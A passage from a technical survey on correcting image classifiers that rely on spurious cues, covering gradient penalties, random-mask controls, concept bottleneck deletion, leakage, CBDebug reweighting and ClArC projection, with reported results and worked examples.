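| Adversarial perturbation and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
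| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

This version of Decoy-MNIST is much harder than the 2017 one, which had a grey square in one corner and on which earlier methods had all done equally well. In the new version, the digit fills one half of the image and a colour that reveals the label fills the other, and the halves swap places at random. "Worst group" means the digit that the network recognises least often. The plant test replaced the real backgrounds with the average background colour.

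Combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds reaches 95.8% on Decoy-MNIST, far more than either method achieves alone. To find out why, Heo and colleagues examined the gradients on the training images. After training with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was tiny (0.0023), but still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit half, because the penalty had flattened both. After training with interval bounds, the decoy gradient was only a twentieth of the digit gradient, but it was large in absolute terms (6.7). The combination made both the decoy gradient and its ratio to the digit gradient small.

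The gradient penalty's score of 46.2% is uncertain. When Heo and colleagues vary the penalty's weight in the appendix, no setting scores above 36.2%, and the entry in bold is 28.1%, the same as Group DRO's score. One of the tables may contain a copying error. The combined method stayed above 87% in most of the settings they tried, so its advantage doesn't depend on the 46.2% figure.

CDEP's results provide little evidence about CDEP itself, because Heo and colleagues used a small network without pretraining in order to treat all the methods alike. Rieger and colleagues had used a network pretrained on ImageNet for the skin images.

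On the skin images, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered it on cancers, none of which has a patch, from 79.6% to 63.2%. The mean of the two accuracies fell from about 68% to about 65%. The network had become more likely to answer "benign", which raised its worst-group accuracy but did not make it better at telling benign lesions from cancers. With adversarial perturbation added, accuracy was 69.6% on the benign lesions and 70.4% on the cancers, a mean of 70%.

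A more direct test was to paint a skin-like colour over the patches in benign images. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with adversarial perturbation, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. The two networks had almost the same worst-group accuracy, but the first seems to have relied on the patch considerably more. The size of the difference is uncertain because the results varied by about 17 points between runs and the painting may have left visible traces.

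### Suppressing the intended feature as well

If a gradient penalty needs strong smoothing, the smoothing may cause much of the effect. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports an unexpected example of this on the original Decoy-MNIST. With the penalty on large weights held fixed, the share of training images with masks hardly affected the older methods' worst-group accuracy, but changing that penalty did affect it. The masks mattered somewhat more on the skin images with added patches.

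General penalties on weights cannot distinguish spurious features from intended ones. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025, *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*) analysed several of them in a linear model with three kinds of input: concepts that an expert knows to be relevant, relevant features that nobody has identified, and spurious features. L2 regularisation, the usual choice, penalises the squares of the weights, and L1 penalises their absolute values. EYE, short for "expert yielded estimates", combines the two and favours the known concepts. Hong and colleagues applied L1 and L2 only to the spurious features and the unidentified relevant ones.

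Suppose the label is u₁ + u₂, where neither feature has been identified, and a spurious feature s equals u₁ + u₂ throughout the training data. Using u₁ and u₂ takes two weights of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. Using s takes one weight of 1, for a penalty of 1, so minimizing the L1 penalty puts all the weight on s. Minimizing the L2 penalty spreads the weight across all three features, but still gives s a weight of 2/3 and u₁ and u₂ only 1/3 each.

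Hong and colleagues found this pattern in synthetic data. All the penalties worked when the spurious feature was correlated only with the known concepts. L1, L2 and EYE failed when it was correlated with the unidentified features or directly with the label, and L1 made the model rely on it more. On MultiNLI, where negation words were the spurious feature, penalties strong enough to suppress those words also harmed the predictions. On handwritten digits with a misleading colour, well-chosen penalties worked.

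A variant that penalises each input according to its estimated causal effect succeeded in all the synthetic tests. But Hong and colleagues had set that effect to 0.001 for the spurious feature and 1 for everything else, so the settings already identified the spurious feature. An accurate annotation mask provides similar information, which is its advantage over a general penalty. A developer can test whether a method uses this information by replacing the masks with wrong ones.

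### The random-mask control

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) ran this test on visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about an image. Models often guess from the question's wording, because some answers are far more common than others for a given type of question. In the VQA-CPv2 dataset, the common answers differ between the training and test sets, so a model that guesses this way scores badly on the test set.

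HINT is meant to make models use the image when answering questions about it. People mark how much each region of the image matters for a question, and training adjusts the model until its gradients rank the regions in the same order. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human ranking reversed, and again with random scores.

| Regions used in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
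| None (baseline) | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% |
| Random | 48.1% |

The result was still 48.1% when they drew new random scores for every pass through the data, which left the model no consistent region to learn. A second method, SCR, scored between 49.1% and 49.2% in all four versions. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, and any two versions of HINT were both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions.

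Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model fit its training data less well, so that it relies less on which answers are common. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQAv2, a dataset where the same answers are common in the training and test data, it lowered accuracy on new questions from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test the idea, they devised a penalty that uses no image regions and pushes the score of every answer, including the right one, towards zero. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

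The human marks had some effect on the explanations. Models trained with them were better at finding relevant regions than models trained with random scores. But even with the human marks, 70% of HINT's correct answers depended most on a region outside the three that people considered most relevant.

Any method that learns from masks should outperform a control that uses random masks. The developer trains the network again with random masks of the same number and size, tunes the penalty's weight just as carefully, and counts only the difference between the two results as the benefit of the original masks. Random masks that often cover the cue would make the comparison too lenient, so it is useful to also test masks on regions known to be harmless.

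*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that a method for visual question answering can pass this test. The method trains a model to answer correctly when it sees only the relevant regions, to be uncertain when it sees only the irrelevant ones, to give the irrelevant ones no importance, and to match the human ranking of the regions' importance. On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, this raised accuracy under changed answer frequencies from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random regions, accuracy fell to 33.3%. Accuracy under unchanged frequencies rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%, so the method did not work by damaging the model's fit.

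The next table compares these gains with those Friedrich and colleagues measured on decoy digits. Both are in percentage points over a model trained without masks.

| Method and task | Correct masks | Random or arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|
| HINT, question answering | +8.1 | +8.0 |
| SCR, question answering | +9.0 | +9.0 |
| CDEP, decoy digits | +18.2 | +17.8 |
| Gradient penalty, decoy digits | +19.9 | +3.3 |
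| VisFIS, question answering | +7.0 | −3.5 |

The gradient penalty and VisFIS evidently learned from the masks, while the other three methods gained almost as much without them. The 10.5-point gap for VisFIS is larger than its real benefit, because the random regions hurt performance. Hiding randomly chosen regions during training, which needs no annotations, reached 39.1%, 4.7 points below VisFIS.

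### Explanations and accuracy can move separately

Explanation penalties rest on the assumption that a model with better explanations will also generalise better. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). For one task, detecting an enlarged heart, they took 90% of the training cases with the condition from one hospital collection, but only 10% of those in the test set. Standard training gave an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 when hospital and diagnosis were unrelated. Adding the penalty from Ross and colleagues lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.57. Changing the data instead, by scrambling the pixels outside the relevant area of the training images, raised it to 0.77.

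This may not have been a fair test of the penalty. Viviano and colleagues tried weights only up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000. The heatmaps barely changed, which suggests the penalty was too weak. The mask was also a crude circle that excluded the edges of the film, although information about the hospital can be present almost anywhere in an X-ray.

Their second task gives stronger evidence that heatmaps can mislead. The task was to detect pneumonia in X-rays, and the spurious feature was whether the beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Standard training had an AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing. One method raised this to 0.68 by penalising differences between the network's activations on the original image and on a scrambled version, yet its heatmaps overlapped slightly less with the area experts had marked (0.08, compared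 with 0.10 for standard training, where 1 is a perfect match). Another method, a gradient penalty, had the best overlap, 0.17, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their full method had the highest accuracy when answer frequencies changed, but its explanations resembled the human ones less than the baseline's did. They also analysed 4 million individual predictions, checking whether each explanation was faithful, meaning that keeping or removing the highlighted regions affected the prediction as expected. Among highly faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for those least like the human ones to about 90% for those most like them. Resemblance made practically no difference when explanations were unfaithful.

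They also tested whether measures of right reasoning, such as stability when irrelevant regions change, help predict a model's accuracy when answer frequencies change. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy under changed frequencies. Adding the measures did not improve the correlation, which was 0.852. These measures therefore can't replace a test on disambiguating data.

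A penalty can also raise a model's score on a test designed to lower the scores of models that guess, even if the model has only switched to another shortcut. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined several such tests, including VQA-CPv2. On one of them, GQA-CP-large, a standard model answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but about two thirds of those answers did not depend properly on the relevant parts of the image. Changing how often each answer occurs had made one shortcut unreliable but left others usable.

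## Deleting concepts from a concept bottleneck model

An explanation penalty discourages a network from using a cue, but many routes from the input to the label stay open. A concept bottleneck model has only one route, which passes through concepts that people have named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build such a model from two parts. The first part, g, gives an input x a score for each concept, such as "black wings" or "bone spur". The second part, f, predicts the label from those scores alone:

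ŷ = f(g(x)).

If f is a linear layer, the score for a class is Σ wⱼsⱼ + b, where sⱼ is the score of concept j and wⱼ is its weight for that class. A person who finds a large weight on "beach" in a bird classifier can set that weight to zero.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. An independent bottleneck fits f to the true concept values. A sequential one fits f to the scores that a trained g produces. A joint one trains both parts together on the label loss plus a multiple of the concept loss. All three need training examples with both concept annotations and labels. The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 annotated concepts, the joint bottleneck misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for standard training. On knee X-rays with ten concepts, it graded arthritis slightly better than standard training did.

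Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck protects against a spurious feature that isn't on the concept list. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of background in training and a different one in the test. Standard training got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the bottlenecks got 48.2% to 49.6% wrong. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Black wings, for example, appear against many kinds of background, so the background is a poor guide to them. The protection should be weaker in Waterbirds, where most birds with webbed feet are on water. Even with 200 species, the protection was incomplete, and the error in the concept scores was about 7%, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make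 a model more robust.

### Correcting one prediction or deleting a concept

If a radiologist sees that the model has mislabeled an artifact as a bone spur, she can replace the "bone spur" score with the true value, and f recalculates the grade. Correcting two concepts per X-ray lowered the typical error on the knee task from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. But a correction changes only one prediction, and it can't remove a spurious feature. When a bird really is on a beach, the "beach" score is already right, and the mistake is in the weight f gives it. Deleting the concept sets that weight to zero for every input.

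A developer might still use corrections to test whether a model relies on the right concepts. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show how such a test can give the wrong impression. Correcting some of the wrong concepts sometimes makes a prediction worse, so researchers have designed training methods that reduce this harm. Lai and colleagues separate the harm H, the average amount by which corrections raise the loss, from the useful gain G, the average amount by which they lower it:

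loss after correction = loss before + H − G.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 0.60. One has a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.20, so it ends at 0.45. The other has a harm of 0.02 and a gain of 0.10, so it ends at 0.52. The second model looks safer to correct only because it responds less to corrections.

Lai and colleagues found this pattern in breast ultrasound. They compared training on the worst possible partial correction of each image with training on the average one. When both models started from the same predictions, worst-case training reduced the harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced the gain by more. In the largest image collection, harm fell by 0.039 and gain by 0.073. The 21 comparisons share models and images, so they are not independent. A test on 146 held-out cases pointed the same way but could have been chance. On bird photographs, with the starting predictions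 fixed, a penalty on harmful corrections left 8.5% of the original harm and 9.3% of the original gain, because the penalised model had almost stopped responding to corrections. When the whole model trained with the penalty, the loss was higher in all 80 concept sets, mostly because the predictions were worse before anyone corrected them.

The audit did not cover deletion, but a small change in predictions can be misleading there too. If deleting "beach" changes few predictions, the concept may have been unimportant, or other concept scores may carry the same information. Measuring accuracy on disambiguating data after the deletion can help distinguish these cases.

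### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

Few datasets have concept annotations for every example. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore start from a network that someone has already trained:

1. Build a concept bank. For each concept, collect the network's activations on images with and without it (50 pairs in their experiments) and compute a concept activation vector cᵢ. The images can come from a different dataset. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, can instead produce the vector from the concept's name.
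2. Project the activations a(x) of each image onto each vector. The score of concept i is sᵢ(x) = a(x)·cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖².
3. Fit a linear layer from these scores to the labels, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

Marks and colleagues use a related kind of concept bottleneck as a baseline for their biography classifier.

Eight medical concepts were almost enough for one skin lesion task, where the AUC was 0.947 compared with 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, 170 concepts were too few, and accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered most of the loss by adding a residual, a second linear layer r that reads the activations directly:

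class score = Σ wᵢsᵢ(x) + b + r(a(x)).

This raised accuracy to 68.0%, but spurious features could again affect the predictions, because the activations contain whatever the original network learned about them. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a side channel might carry the concept a person is trying to edit.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested concept deletion in ten experiments with MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by object and context. In one experiment, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures did not, so they deleted the weight of "dog" for the class "table". Across the ten experiments, deletion alone raised accuracy on the affected class from 65.6% to 68.6%. Deleting a large positive weight lowers the class's score relative to the others, so they also tried scaling up the class's remaining weights to keep the total the same.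 If "dog" had a weight of 3, "wood" 2 and "legs" 1, the last two would double to 4 and 2. With this adjustment, accuracy reached 75.0%, compared with 85.9% for fine-tuning on images from the test setting.

With the residual, the same edit raised accuracy from 65.7% to only 71.3%. The residual was fitted while "dog" was still in the bottleneck and was not refitted after the deletion. Refitting it on the original pictures could make it rely on the dogs in them, replacing the deleted concept.

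### Letting people choose the deletions

In the tests above, the researchers knew which concept to delete. They then recruited 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers to choose which concepts to delete without knowing the spurious feature. Each participant worked through nine scenarios. The screen showed the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and participants could delete any of them. They did not learn the classifier's accuracy until they had finished. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds per scenario.

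| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class, no residual | With residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Same number of concepts, chosen at random | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Participants' choice | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy choice, using test accuracy | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning on images from the test setting | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Without the residual, the participants achieved about half the gain of fine-tuning and just over 80% of the gain of greedy deletion, which repeatedly deletes the concept whose removal raises test accuracy most. All 30 participants improved the classifier on average, though only eight improved it in every scenario. This time the residual hardly reduced the gain from deletion. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP concepts here, which described the images better in their other tests, so the residual may have had less left to explain.

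The improvement varied between scenarios. Without the residual, the participants raised accuracy from 52.0% to 78.7% where keyboards had appeared with cats in training, but only from 42.0% to 45.9% where televisions had appeared with fireplaces. In the television scenario, the greedy choice reached only 48.3% and fine-tuning reached 88.0%, so better choices from the ten concepts would not have closed the gap. The deletions did little harm to the other classes. With the residual, accuracy on keyboards rose by 26.8 points and overall accuracy on the five classes rose by 4.7, close to the 5.4-point rise that would have occurred if the other four classes had not changed.

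Inspection gets harder as the number of concepts grows. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis of a post-hoc bottleneck for CIFAR-10 found about 500 nonzero weights, or roughly 50 for each of the ten classes. Someone who checks only the top ten weights for each class would leave most of them unexamined and in place.

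### Information that survives a deletion

Setting the weight of "water background" to zero removes that concept's score from the calculation, but other scores can still depend on the water. This is leakage, which here means that the score for one concept carries information about another.

Suppose a bird classifier also scores "webbed feet" and "duck-like body", and that every waterbird has both features and no landbird has either. The scores below are invented.

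| Picture | "Webbed feet" | "Duck-like body" | 7 × first score − 5 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Landbird on water | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, both concept scores give the correct label for every image, so concept accuracy doesn't reveal that water raises both scores. Suppose the developer deletes "water background" and the classifier computes the probability of a waterbird as σ(10(s − 0.5)), where σ is the logistic function and s is the "webbed feet" score. Moving a waterbird from water to land still lowers this probability from 98% to 73%.

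Retraining the linear layer can make this worse. In the last column, weights of 7 and −5 cancel the information about the bird and recover the background exactly. If the training set contains only the first and last kinds of picture, those weights separate the two labels perfectly. The layer could then classify by background even though no background concept remains.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They scored images from a set with no 4s or 5s for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer was always no, so the correct labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a network given only the two scores classified the digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary for a concept, so it also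 reflects other differences between the images. The leakage occurred even though the concept scorer had finished training before the odd-or-even task began.

Another of their experiments resembles deleting a concept. The label depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had scores for only two of them. Predicting the label from the true values of those two gives an AUC of 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because joint training had encoded information about the missing concept in the two scores. Either score alone predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

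Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the leakage in the bird example, since both scores fall on the correct side of 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues caution that rounding does not solve the problem in general. In their tests, even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images.

### Measuring leakage

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses it to define leakage from concept 2 into the score for concept 1:

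I(s₁; c₂) > I(c₁; c₂),

where s₁ is the score for concept 1, and c₁ and c₂ are the true values. If the four kinds of picture in the bird example are equally common, truly having webbed feet carries no information about the background. The "webbed feet" score carries one bit, enough to identify the background with certainty.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns such differences into leakage scores for information about other concepts and about the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two such measures to four types of bottleneck. One type, ECBM, scores almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore not very reassuring if the model has a side channel.

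*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that ordinary accuracy doesn't expose leakage either. The paper proposes predicting the label from the concepts least correlated with it, once using their true values and once using the learned scores. If the learned scores do better, they contain extra information about the label. A developer who has deleted a concept can also check for leakage by training a probe to predict that concept from the remaining scores.

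Espinosa Zarlenga argues against eliminating leakage altogether. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and without leakage a bottleneck can't use relevant information missing from the list. A classifier without the concept "scales", for example, may struggle to recognise reptiles. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts. He accepts that leakage may help a model use spurious features, but regards this as a general problem of neural networks. For someone deleting a concept, it is the main problem, because the leakage that lets a model use scales without a concept for them can also let it keep using the background after that concept is deleted.

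### Deleting and retraining with a person's feedback

Retraining lets a model make up for deleted concepts, but using the spurious feature still improves its fit to the original data. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, which addresses this with a penalty. It works on prototype networks, whose concepts are image patches instead of words. The network compares parts of a new image with patches it learned from the training images, then adds up the similarities to score each class.

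The user looks at the images that best match each prototype and marks any prototype that responds to something irrelevant. The software stores a cut-out of the irrelevant patch. Further training then penalises prototypes for responding to the cut-out and rewards them for continuing to respond to patches the user has approved. A cut-out applies to every image, unlike an annotation mask, which covers only one.

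Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training images of three bird species. With one marked example per square, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a network trained without the squares. An earlier method that uses pixel masks did worse, even with masks for every training image. Reliance on natural backgrounds was harder to remove. When the user rejected tree branches as evidence for one species, the network started using a chain instead. Two rounds of feedback raised the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect), from 0.56 to 0.62 over five species. On the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues studied, several rounds raised the average F1 from 0.26 to 0.54.

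Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, change the data instead. Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to estimate which training images go against the spurious correlation, and then gives those images more weight. The weights come from a technique called permutation weighting:

1. For every training image, record its label y and its scores v for the deleted concepts.
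2. Copy this list and shuffle the labels, which breaks any link between labels and scores.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability η(y, v) that a given pair comes from the shuffled list.
4. Give each image the weight u = η / (1 − η).

If a pair such as "waterbird" with a high "forest" score is 15 times as common in the shuffled list as in the original, then η is 15/16 and the image gets a weight of 15. This method works with continuous scores, whereas group DRO needs each image to belong to a definite group.

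The table shows the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user's deletions on Waterbirds. The last column gives the weights that would make bird and background independent, calculated here from the true group sizes.

| Group | Training images | CBDebug's average weight | Weight for full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
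| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the original data, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land. After CBDebug's weighting, the figures are about 88% and 39%. If bird type and background were independent, both would be 74%. The concept scores therefore identify the birds on atypical backgrounds well enough to weaken the correlation but not to remove it.

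CBDebug also alters images with low weights, since these usually follow the spurious correlation. It pastes in patches of a deleted concept, or blends the image with a picture of that concept, and keeps the label. For example, it may add bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water. CBDebug then retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

### What six users' deletions achieved

Enouen and Galhotra had six computer science graduate students choose which concepts to delete from PIP-Net, a prototype network that learned roughly 100 to 200 visual concepts, and from a post-hoc bottleneck that used about 10 to 30 named concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation across the six debugging sessions (across three trained models for the first row). The MetaShift task was to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious feature was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

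| Method | Waterbirds, PIP-Net | Waterbirds, post-hoc | MetaShift, PIP-Net | MetaShift, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Deletion alone | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Deletion, ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | – | 52.4 ± 1.4 | – |
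| Reweighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| Altered images only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug (both) | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and damaged the post-hoc bottleneck. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the bottleneck had so few concepts that it relied on the background instead of useful ones. The deletions may also have biased its predictions towards one class, because they set the deleted concepts' weights to zero without rescaling the others. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds varied greatly between sessions (61.2 ± 18.8), which would fit this second explanation.

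Ordinary retraining brought in new background concepts. On Waterbirds, the original post-hoc bottleneck had relied on concepts such as "beach", "sea", "forest" and "tree". After users deleted such concepts and the linear layer was retrained, "water" and "bamboo" were among its five most important concepts. The users had reviewed only the concepts the model was using, so other background concepts remained in the bank. "Green primary color" also entered the top five for landbirds. It is meant to describe the bird, but CLIP scores the whole picture, so green leaves may raise the score too. After CBDebug, the top five for both classes named only properties of birds.

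*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate the result of retraining a model without a concept, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. Influence functions approximate how a trained model would change if its training data changed. An accurate estimate would presumably reproduce the weakness of ordinary retraining, including the switch from "beach" to "water".

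The large variation makes some comparisons in the table unreliable. On Waterbirds with the post-hoc bottleneck, reweighting alone and full CBDebug differ by 3.7 points, but each has a standard deviation of more than 15, so it is unclear whether altering the images helped or hurt. Both clearly improved on the original 25.8%. Users who reviewed the same post-hoc model also disagreed more than those who reviewed the same PIP-Net model. Average agreement between pairs was 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift, compared with 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net.

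Enouen and Galhotra also used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old language model, to choose the deletions for the post-hoc bottleneck. On Waterbirds, deleting those concepts alone lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 2.5%, while CBDebug, using the same deletions, raised it to 58.3%. On the celebrity faces, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

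Most of CBDebug's gain comes from reweighting the training data, so its success only partly supports repair inside the model. The bottleneck mainly provides a substitute for group labels that is easier to obtain. CBDebug's best result on Waterbirds, 79.4%, is well below the 92.9% of deep feature reweighting, which uses true group labels. The two methods were tested on different networks, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide, but a developer who already has group labels has little reason to estimate them from concept scores.

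## Removing a concept direction from a trained network

A concept bottleneck needs a list of named concepts. A smaller edit may be enough if the developer already knows the cue and has examples with and without it. The examples define a direction in the network's activations, and the edit removes that direction before the activations reach the later layers. The edit usually leaves the weights unchanged and needs no group labels for the training set. However, it removes whatever the network encodes along that direction, including any information the classifier is meant to use.

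### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders and colleagues call their version Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. They group heatmaps to find the images with an artifact, then fit a unit-length concept activation vector v to those images and clean images of the same class. This vector is the artifact's direction, and they use it in two ways.

Augmentative ClArC freezes the network up to a chosen layer and fine-tunes the rest. During fine-tuning, it adds the artifact's direction to the activations of randomly chosen images from every class (half of the images in the ImageNet experiments). The artifact then no longer predicts any one class. This resembles rebalancing the data, but it also works for cues that cannot be pasted onto an image.

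Projective ClArC involves no further training of the network. It replaces each activation vector a with

h(a) = a − v (v · (a − z)),

where z is the average activation of images without the artifact. This sets the component along v to its value for the average clean image and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), z = (2, 1) and an image has a = (4, 2). Then v · a = 4 and v · z = 2, so the image lies 2 units too far along v. Subtracting 2v gives (2.8, 0.4), whose component along v is 2, the same as for z.

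The method assumes that the network encodes everything else at right angles to v. If so, the activations of clean images hardly vary along v, and the projection barely changes them.

### Results on ImageNet, skin lesions and faces

Anders and colleagues compared the augmentative form with ordinary fine-tuning on 100 ImageNet classes. The two did equally well on unaltered images. When they added the artifact's direction to every image's activations, the augmentative form did far better for all four artifacts they examined. The best layer depended on the artifact. It was the input for a jigsaw cutting pattern and a deep layer for mannequin heads.

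They tested the projective form in a similar way. The table gives the network's average scores for unaltered images, images shifted along v, and shifted images after projection. The ImageNet figures are rescaled class scores, and the others are probabilities.

| Dataset and artifact | Score for | Unaltered | Shifted | Shifted, then projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mannequin heads | Correct class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
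| ImageNet, mannequin heads | "Stole" | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| ISIC, band-aids | Correct class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| ISIC, band-aids | Benign mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Adience faces, shirt collars | "Male" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The recovery in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding any multiple of v to an activation and then projecting v out gives the same result as projecting alone:

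h(a + kv) = h(a),

whatever v represents. On the ISIC skin photographs, a direction fitted at the input layer did not represent band-aids at all, yet projecting it out still raised the correct class's probability from 0.38 to 0.83. The last column is better read as a rough measure of what projection does to ordinary images. It did little to the ImageNet and ISIC scores but pushed the faces towards "female".

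Two other checks are more informative. When Anders and colleagues coloured the test digits instead of shifting activations, the projected network did better than the original, while a network with a random direction projected out did much worse. On ISIC, heatmaps after projection showed less relevance on the band-aids and more on the lesions. Anders and colleagues caution that projection won't improve a network's ability to generalise, because the weights never adapt to use other features.

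The faces come from the Adience photo collection. Their network classified gender in these photos with 94% accuracy, relying partly on shirt collars. They fitted the collar direction on pictures of men, since few women in the data wore collars. Men with collars often had visible ears as well, and projection suppressed both features. On pictures of women, the collar detector sometimes responded to long hair or a pearl necklace. Projection at the deepest layer tested corrected 8.4% of the misclassified men and 3.1% of the misclassified women, but it introduced errors for 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women who had been classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell because the network had already classified most people correctly.

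### Collateral damage and the angle between directions

The loss of intended information depends on the angle θ between the cue's direction v and the intended feature's direction w, if both have length 1. One more unit of the intended feature moves an activation by w. After projection, the movement is only w − v cos θ. A later layer that reads the intended feature along w therefore registers

w · (w − v cos θ) = 1 − cos² θ = sin² θ.

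At 90 degrees it registers the full unit of the intended signal, at 60 degrees 0.75, and at 30 degrees only 0.25. Refitting the later layer could compensate by giving more weight to the remaining signal, but projection alone leaves the old weights unchanged.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, tested whether concept directions are at right angles to each other. In a network trained on ISIC, clean photographs varied considerably along the direction for light reflections. Pale skin and white skin patches, which may matter for the diagnosis, activated it strongly. In a network trained on synthetic birds, a green box added as an artifact shared its direction with the features of the class it made the network predict. Projecting out the box's direction lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%.

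The way a developer fits the direction also matters. Bareeva and colleagues added the green box to images, recorded how the activations changed, and compared the change with two fitted directions. With matched pairs of images, the weights of a linear classifier had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the true change, while a direction based on the average difference between activations with and without the box had 0.82. By the same arithmetic as above, projecting out the first direction would remove about 1% of the box's effect and the second about 68%. With ordinary dataset images, the similarities fell to 0.04 and 0.56. The linear classifier's weights only have to separate the examples, so they can also reflect noise and unrelated features.

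### Correcting only some inputs

A feature can be spurious for one class and intended for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a horse classifier that relies on the striped hurdles in show-jumping pictures. Removing the hurdle direction from every image could also remove stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras.

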